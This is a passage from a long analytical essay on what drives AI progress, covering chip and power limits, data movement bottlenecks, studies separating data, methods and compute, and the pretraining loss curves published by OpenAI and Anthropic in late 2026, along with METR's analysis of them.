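| Computing capacity of the largest single site | 3.3× | 7 months |
| New computing capacity added worldwide | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest single site | 2.3× | 10 months |

Training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips forever. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that a frontier training run occupied about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI capacity while it lasted. If runs grow fivefold each year and capacity grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles annually, reaching 10 per cent in 2027 and 40 per cent in 2029. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that a single company owns between 10 and 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips. On current trends, a run would therefore need all of its developer's chips at some point between 2027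 and 2029.

In practice, the developer would reach this limit sooner, because it also needs chips for experiments and for its users. Longer runs would help, but Epoch AI says that frontier training has reportedly settled at around two months. Once a developer reaches the limit, its runs can grow only as fast as its supply of chips. At 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase in training compute takes 30 months, compared with 17 months at the old rate. Progress on pretraining loss would slow but not stop.

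The largest laboratories can postpone this by taking a bigger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, both faster than new capacity is growing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

### Power and construction time

The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts each. They think power stations and grid connections now under construction in the United States can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts, so power should not stop growth before the end of the decade. But a run at the top of their range would need well over 10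 gigawatts.

Construction time may matter sooner. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts construction time at two years for a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, and four to five years for Meta's larger Hyperion site. Significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. As sites grow, developers have to commit money earlier, before they know what the previous generation of models will earn.

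### The limit from moving data between chips

A laboratory with enough chips and power still has to make the chips work together. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates how large a training run can get before that becomes impractical.

In each training step, the chips process one batch of text, combine their corrections and update the parameters. To finish a larger run in the same three months, the laboratory must split the arithmetic among more chips, so each chip gets a smaller piece. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² reads and writes of memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the memory traffic only to a quarter. The chips also have more results to exchange. Eventually they spend more time waiting for data than calculating. In Epoch's model this happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A laboratory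 can do larger runs, but it wastes more and more of its hardware.

The second limit, the "latency wall", is absolute for a run of fixed length, because a message between chips takes a minimum time however little data it carries. In Epoch's example, a model has 120 layers, each needing two matrix multiplications on the way forward to make a prediction and two on the way back to correct it. Each step therefore requires 480 exchanges, one after another. At 9 microseconds each, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit into three months. With 4 million tokens per batch, the model processes about 7.3 quadrillion tokens, enough for about 365 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch rounds this to 400 trillion, which corresponds to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

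Larger batches would ease both limits, because the model would need fewer steps. Returns diminish beyond a certain batch size, but nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what that size is for the largest models. Using a more optimistic published estimate, Epoch AI raises the first limit from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grows 5 times a year from there, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs about 260 trillion tokens, which is close to the effective stock of public text. By this estimate, the two limits would be reached at almost the same time. If larger batches work, text would run short first.

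### Memory chips and the evidence from prices

A price rise is better evidence of scarcity than any of these stock estimates, because it shows that buyers already want more than sellers can supply at the old price. A component shortage that limits production is also good evidence. In March 2026 Epoch AI reported that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, had limited AI chip production in 2025, while the processors themselves had not. There is also some evidence from prices. In 2026 The Decoder reported that the demands of AI agents were pushing DeepSeek's rivals to raise prices and cap usage, though DeepSeek itself charged far less.

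There is no such pressure on ordinary web text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 per cent of which came from collections that Nvidia had released to the public. Expert work is expensive, but total spending on it is still small. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. Epoch AI had argued that laboratories would start to spend more on data than on compute if data became the bottleneck, but they are still far from doing so.

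Prices and spending therefore favour the compute explanation for 2026, but they don't settle the matter, because laboratories buy many of their chips to serve customers. A shortage caused by customer demand is weak evidence of what would make the next model more capable.

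## Which inputs past gains came from

Prices show what laboratories are short of now, but not what made their earlier models better. Researchers have tried to find that out by retraining old and new models under controlled conditions and by statistically analysing released models. Two recent results seem to conflict. A controlled experiment from September 2026 found that better text had helped much more than better model design, while a statistical study from February 2026 found that compute had accounted for most of the improvement.

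Both kinds of study measure the compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a given result has fallen.

### Swapping recipes and text

The September experiment used one open model recipe and one public body of text, or corpus, for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe covers the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters and the settings for both. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo 2's, a predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, which its makers filtered with a program trained to predict which pages improve a model.

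The researchers trained a model for each of the 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven corpora, using about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per model, and ran further tests at budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They ranked the models using OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't use pretraining loss because a model predicts best the kind of text it trained on.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, and changing the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. A model trained on 2025 text therefore needed about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match one trained on 2019 text with 10¹⁹ FLOP.

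The researchers also checked whether new recipes work only with new text. They modelled each of the 49 scores as an average plus an amount for the recipe and an amount for the corpus. This model explained 88 per cent of the variation, leaving 12 per cent for noise and for any special fit between a recipe and a corpus. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a similar result from a different experiment. It compares a new architecture with a standard one on two corpora, and the new architecture's advantage grew with scale at a similar rate on both.

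The two gains still don't multiply. Twelve times 3.7 is 44, but the researchers measured a joint improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. On these tests, much of the gain from the new recipe seems to overlap with the gain from the new text.

### What small runs miss

At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens of text. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute. The researchers expect text quality to matter less for models of that size. A large model has enough capacity to learn from the good text even when much of the rest is mediocre, but a small model has little to spare. Heavy filtering also leaves a laboratory with less text, which it then has to repeat more often.

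The choice of tests matters too. The Pile, which mixes 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and computer code, unsurprisingly did worse than the older OpenWebText on tests made up of questions in ordinary English. The corpora would probably have ranked differently on coding tests.

The 12-fold gain came from choosing better pages, mostly out of the same public crawl of the web. It is not clear support for the data explanation, because even the smallest corpus held more text than the largest run needed at that ratio. Selecting from a fixed set of pages can bring only limited gains, and the researchers did not test synthetic text or expert-written data, which laboratories now use to get past that limit.

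Most importantly, they argue that model research contributed mainly by making large runs possible at all. In a large run, the corrections to the parameters can blow up or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become hopelessly slow. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data "utterly dwarfed" most recent changes in method, but makes a similar point about the earlier ones. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), large-scale training became practical only with Adam, a procedure for adjusting the parameters that works better on large networks than its simpler predecessors. Runs small enough to succeed without such inventions can't be used to measure their value.

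### Gains that grow with compute

Small runs can also understate the benefit of an invention that works at every size but helps more at larger ones. The best evidence is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They began with a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current chatbots. They removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements, including the change from the older LSTM network to the transformer, reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements,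 they estimated a total gain of less than a hundredfold.

They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. According to their fitted curves, ten times the compute cuts the transformer's reducible loss by about 19 per cent and the LSTM's by about 14 per cent. This difference compounds as compute increases, and the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. Extended to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the curves imply a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. Dividing compute between model size and text as Hoffmann's team advised gives a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold.

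Gundlach and colleagues compare the logarithms of the factors because the factors multiply. On that measure, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total, and the transformer and Hoffmann's advice together account for 88 per cent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) originally estimated the transformer's share at about 20 per cent.

The exact figures are unreliable, but there is much better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. If the gap between the two slopes were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves made to match a measured loss. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might reduce the transformer's advantage.

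Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms (A). With T at 10, improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving it to 20 adds nothing until T grows as well. Gundlach's experiments are too small to "show conclusively", as Cunningham and colleagues write, that the usual model, which multiplies A by T, is wrong. But if the pattern holds, a laboratory that stopped adding compute would also lose much of what looks like progress in algorithms, which favours the compute explanation.

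Any annual rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of this series grows by about 63 per cent a year. Measured against ordinary transformers, it stays at twice theirs, so the annual growth is zero.

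Their total leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the original 22,000, and some readers concluded that better data must explain it. One of Gundlach's co-authors rejects that reading in *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, because the team ran no experiments on datasets and measured only loss. The paper cites a study by another group, though, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most older web corpora were within threefold of one another. That group claimed a tenfold gain for its own new corpus. So data may still provide a large gain at somewhat greater scale, but the gain depends heavily on which corpora are compared.

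### A regression on 809 models

Experiments on frontier models cost too much for outsiders, so some researchers study the models that developers have released. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. The benchmark was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They estimated each model's training compute as 6ND and fitted this equation:

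log-odds of the score = constant + compute effect + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so a score of 50 per cent gives 0 and 84.6 per cent gives 1.7. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others with the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

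Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so other effects can be expressed as multiples of compute. At equal compute, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than those from the first. Since 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79 is about 7.5, progress shared across developers had the same effect as about 7.5 times the compute. By the same conversion, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, which was about the largest effect for any developer, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently.

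The next table applies the equation to two pairs of models. One pair is the best model of the first period and the best of the last. The other is an early model that scored over 15 per cent and the smallest later model that also did.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small models: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
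| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Between the two best models, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which by this calculation would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed. GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size. In the other comparison, compute fell 50-fold while the score barely changed, so better methods and data made up the difference. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32 per cent of the variation in scores, and the equation left 47 per cent unexplained.

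### How far to trust the 5,000-fold figure

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is eight times the largest run that Epoch AI lists. They therefore repeated the analysis without that website's estimates. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute grows about 80-fold. They report that compute still contributes most, at +1.5.

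This check is weaker than it looks. Its listed contributions add up to 1.2, but the printed total is 2.5 and the two scores differ by 1.8. The 80-fold growth in compute is also doubtful. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The team's compute figure for it matches a calculation with all 671 billion. Counting only the active parameters gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Counting all of them would also make DeepSeek-V3 look less efficient than it is.

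Two details in the regression are also reasons for caution. Among the larger half of major developers' models, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47. At that rate, even a 5,000-fold increase would account for only 1.7 of the 2.5 points. The whole gain from shared progress had also arrived by the end of the middle period, in June 2024. Pretraining loss improved more slowly between 2023 and 2025 too, but a change in which models developers submitted to the leaderboard could also explain why the gains from shared progress stopped.

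So compute probably contributed more than any other single input to the best non-reasoning models of this period, though Mertens and colleagues are too confident in putting its share at 80 to 90 per cent. They left out reasoning models because nobody had good data on how much compute those models use while answering. When they added ten of them, frontier progress depended less on training compute.

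### Yearly gains on a common scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) finds a more even split. The paper first puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark gets a difficulty number. A model should score about 50 per cent on a benchmark when the two numbers are equal. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

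To separate compute from everything else, the team assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, since Meta used the same recipe within each family. The average was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Since e raised to the power of 0.297/0.168 is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

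Better methods and data therefore supplied about 0.3 of the 0.55 units, and compute the other 0.25. Compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to supply that much at this k, and its actual growth is close to that.

The agreement is reassuring, but the sixfold estimate depends on three families of four models each. The k for Llama 3.1 alone implies a gain of about 20-fold a year, and the k for Llama 2 about fourfold, within a full range of 1-fold to 50-fold. Other methods on much the same data gave central estimates from 2.7-fold to 20-fold. Estimating the gain from individual models that match an older one with less compute is even riskier. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Annualised, that would be a gain of more than 200 million-fold.

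In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews these estimates and guesses that methods become 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. That rate seems odd to Ho because it would make DeepSeek-V3's methods a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks that better data and a few inventions whose advantage grows with scale both play an important part, but isn't sure that either explanation fits the numbers.

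### What distorts the statistics

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, makes efficiency look better than it is, because researchers usually count only the compute for the small model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model in the table above, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. Part of the 50-fold saving therefore comes from not counting the compute Nvidia had already used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues left out the distilled models they knew of, but developers often don't say which models they distilled, or how much synthetic text they used.

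Undisclosed data is also hard to separate from engineering skill, because Mertens and colleagues include good datasets and teacher models in their definition of secret sauce. A company that bought better text looks the same in their results as one with cleverer engineers. Their equation has no separate term for data quality, so better text raises the period effect if everyone can use it and the developer effect if it is private.

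Estimates of progress in methods can also be biased because laboratories choose their budgets after seeing how well their methods work. Suppose a laboratory finds a good method in small tests and then decides to train on a lot of text. A regression that doesn't account for the quality of the method will attribute too much of the result to the amount of text, and so underestimate progress in methods. If the laboratory instead uses the better method to train on less text, the regression will overestimate that progress. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The regression estimated 16.5 per cent in the first case and 93 per cent in the second.

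Whitfill also compared the exponent for data in the 2024 study, about 0.04, with the 0.37 that Besiroglu's team got from controlled runs. Taken at face value, the difference means that the study overstated progress about ninefold, though Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Whitfill recommends more experiments, but these would again have the problem of small scale.

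### A fixed budget and a moving frontier

The two results seem to conflict because they measure different things. The September experiment measured what made a fixed budget go further. Every comparison in it holds compute constant, so it could not show any gain from compute. The regression on 809 models measured what improved the best models, whose compute budgets grew enormously. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates, compute grows more than 15,000-fold in six years, compared with the 15-fold joint gain from public recipes and text at small scale. Text could easily have been the more useful improvement at a given budget while compute contributed more to the best models.

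The answer also changes with the period. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) argues that most progress in the two years to May 2025 came from algorithms. On this view, a developer with only GPT-4's compute and the latest methods could have built a model not much worse than o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of that spring. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it covers the reasoning models that Mertens and colleagues left out. The post also warns against counting bought data as algorithmic progress. A company that pays people to build training tasks is accumulating an expensive asset, as it does with chips, and that asset can't be reduced to a few ideas that others might copy.

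These shares don't directly show which input is the bottleneck, since an input that grew thousands of times over can account for most of past progress even if each doubling did little. Gundlach's experiments come closest to showing what more of an input would add now, because they suggest that some of the gain from better methods depends on continued growth in compute.

These studies barely test the behaviour explanation. The September experiment stopped after pretraining and used tests with answer keys. Gundlach and colleagues leave out instruction tuning, which makes a model more useful without lowering its pretraining loss. The two statistical studies do include models that developers had trained to be good assistants, but they don't separate the effect of that training from the effects of data, distillation and engineering skill. Almost all their benchmarks also have answer keys, so a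 chatbot that became kinder or less evasive without answering more questions correctly would show little progress.

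## What the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Outsiders who study AI progress usually have to infer what a laboratory did from the models it released. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their successive models, which laboratories rarely share. These losses describe the base model, so post-training doesn't affect them. The two curves therefore serve as a natural experiment that separates better text prediction from other causes of progress. If a chatbot improves while its base model's loss stays the same, the improvement probably came from one of those other causes.

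### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November Pachocki published results for 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested the base models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for tracking training runs, says OpenAI used private code in the same way to judge GPT-4.5. A model can't score well on unseen code by remembering it, the way it can on benchmark questions copied across the web.

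The table gives the losses listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and the perplexity calculated from each loss. The last column is AECI, Anthropic's own index of general capability, which is separate from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | – |
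| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| Model that began producing new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | – |

These perplexities are much lower than the 21.5 in the chocolate example because code is far more predictable than prose. Code follows strict grammar and often repeats the same names.

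Pachocki prefers to call base models compressors. A good predictor can help shrink a file, because a program can store likely tokens in very few bits and use more bits only for unlikely ones. Dividing log-perplexity by the natural logarithm of 2 gives the bits needed per token. Storing OpenAI's code would take about 1.31 bits per token with GPT-4 and about 1.10 with the model whose log-perplexity is 0.76, a reduction of about a sixth.

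Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. No theory gives special significance to a perplexity of exactly 2, which falls within this range and means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely candidates for every token. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki could be right about when OpenAI's models will reach 0.70 but wrong about what they will be able to do.

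### Flat loss and rising capability

Mowshowitz points out on Don't Worry About the Vase that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the one exception.

The losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

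GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answer without a long chain of reasoning first, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of a better base model. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its AECI score 10 points higher. So at OpenAI in this period, a larger pretraining run brought less than half the gain that came with o3's reasoning and extra training. GPT-4.5's post-training may also have been better than GPT-4o's, in which case the base model accounts for less than the full 10 points. OpenAI has not published the compute for GPT-4.5's pretraining or for o3's reasoning and extra training, so it is unclear which took less.

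The loss also doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of inference compute. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months in 2024, developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and they spent more compute on each answer. None of these changes shows up in the loss, since writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity either.

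The years when OpenAI's loss was flat fit poorly with the idea that data alone limits progress. If text had run out, loss and then benchmark scores should have levelled off. OpenAI's loss did, but its models' scores kept rising. Those years offer little support to the behaviour explanation either. The gains came from post-training, but AECI measures success at tasks, not whether people find a model's conduct acceptable.

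### The wall of 2024

In late 2024, many news reports suggested that pretraining had reached a limit and that larger models were no longer much better than smaller ones. The loss figures confirm that OpenAI's released models had stopped getting much better at predicting text, but they don't confirm that pretraining had reached a limit.

GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4 and its loss was clearly lower, which would not have happened if scaling had reached a limit. The improvement may have disappointed people who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but their complaint was about how useful the lower loss was, which the scaling laws do not predict.

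According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter, while its researchers worked towards reasoning models. If a cheaper model predicts text as well as its predecessor, its developer has become more efficient, but a plot of loss against release date shows only a flat line.

Raschka argued during 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing and had just become boring compared with reinforcement learning. The losses of 2026 support this. They improved again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 OpenAI had made what Mowshowitz calls "a huge leap" from GPT-5.2. An unreleased internal model was better still. A permanent shortage of text was therefore not what had kept OpenAI's loss flat. OpenAI may still have needed better data to resume progress, but the curve doesn't show whether it did.

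### The break in February 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how sharply the trend had changed. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the internal model. The lines fitted best with the breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

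The exact ratio is uncertain because this kind of curve has four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) and OpenAI published only 13 points. METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Loss also fell unevenly before the break. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the early line's rate of 0.022 a year, that drop would take more than three and a half years, about as long as the whole period before the break. So nearly all of the early decline came in one step at the start, and the line's slope is low because it averages that step with a long flat stretch.

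Some of the fall after February only brought the loss back to an earlier level. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. A straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 in November 2026 falls by about 0.04 a year. That is nearly twice as steep as METR's early line but about a quarter as steep as its late one.

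Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at METR's new rate, about a year and a half at 0.04 a year, and nearly three years at the old rate.

### Anthropic's reply

Pachocki had published the figures as part of a proposal that laboratories set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study of scaling laws, responded with Anthropic's own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but describes three drawbacks of using it to set limits.

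Loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, as the Sonnet models show. A laboratory can also change its measured loss by arranging training or formatting the test differently. A cap on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

The second drawback matters for anyone reading the curves, even without a cap. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Real differences between models are much smaller, but so are the differences in loss that people try to interpret.

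Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on general capability.

The levels of the two companies' loss curves can't be compared, because each company tested its models on its own text, but the slopes are more informative. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

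This is more evidence against a general wall in 2024 and 2025. If the whole industry had run out of useful text, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off as well. Any explanation of OpenAI's sharp break also has to be consistent with the weaker break at Anthropic.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives the most ordinary explanation. It argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problems and used everything it had learned in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint.

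OpenAI also had what gw calls a compute overhang, meaning more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Spud and GPT-6.2 are about five or six months apart, and outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. OpenAI therefore had time for a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out, but doesn't claim to know that it happened.

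This account fits the evidence well because it explains why GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5, and why the break was weaker at Anthropic, which had less catching up to do. If it is right, the difficulty of making large runs work, rather than text or chips, limited OpenAI's pretraining in the flat years. That difficulty belongs with the rival explanation based on better algorithms. The account also implies that OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly again once the company has used up its stored research and spare chips.

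New data centres may also have contributed to the fall in loss. A very large model needs chips with enough memory to hold it, both in training and when answering users. OpenAI's first gigawatt-scale campus, in Abilene, was due for completion in 2026, which fits the timing. If bigger machines caused the fall, that would support the compute explanation. To test this, researchers would need to plot the losses against training compute. Raschka asked for that plot, but OpenAI gave only dates.

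According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. The industry's largest training runs use more compute than that, so better methods or better data must account for much of the models' improvement. Chips could still have been scarce, because Anthropic also needs them for the experiments that lead to better methods.

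Some observers suspect that AI systems have started to speed up research. Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027 and, according to Lorica, expects AI to contribute to them, but this puts the largest effect in the future. The research behind models released around February 2026 was mostly done in 2025 or earlier, when AI systems were much less useful as researchers. AI systems may have contributed more to the later part of the fall. Outsiders can hardly check this, since even METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its key evidence redacted.

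### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

The models' losses per token may not be directly comparable, because their tokenizers differ. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o uses o200k, which has about twice as many. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text in fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token, just as splitting "chocolate" in two lowered it. If o200k needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91.

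If OpenAI didn't correct for the 2024 change of tokenizer, the curve makes the period from GPT-4 to GPT-4o look flatter than it was. METR's ratio would then be too high, because the early slope is too shallow. But the 2024 change can't have produced a fall in 2026, and another move to a larger vocabulary would have raised the measured loss.

Ord's worry about code is harder to dismiss. Developers have trained recent models on more code, so they may have become better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of the routine work that still improves pretraining. To avoid this problem, Patel and Han ranked the models in the September experiment on yearly recipes and text by benchmark scores instead of loss (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026). Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) had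 already built a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English and code, so that researchers need not assume that loss on one kind represents loss on the rest.

Ivanov measured the perplexity of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. All the material was written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one collection did well on the others, which is somewhat reassuring. But each collection combined three datasets, and the agreement between individual datasets was sometimes weaker. OpenAI used code from a single company, which is closer to one dataset than to a broad collection.

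Measurement error probably didn't cause the sudden bend in OpenAI's loss curve in early 2026, though it may have exaggerated it. The test set was small, but all the models predicted the same code, so an unusually hard or easy sample would affect them all in much the same way and is unlikely to create such a bend. Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also seems to have fallen faster that year.

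### Capability scores have no matching break

Capability scores did not show a matching speed-up in 2026, at least on the broadest measures, though they should have if better base models make better chatbots. On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a note about the mismatch. According to Techkoll, they found no break at the corresponding time in either ECI or METR's own capability index, MCI.

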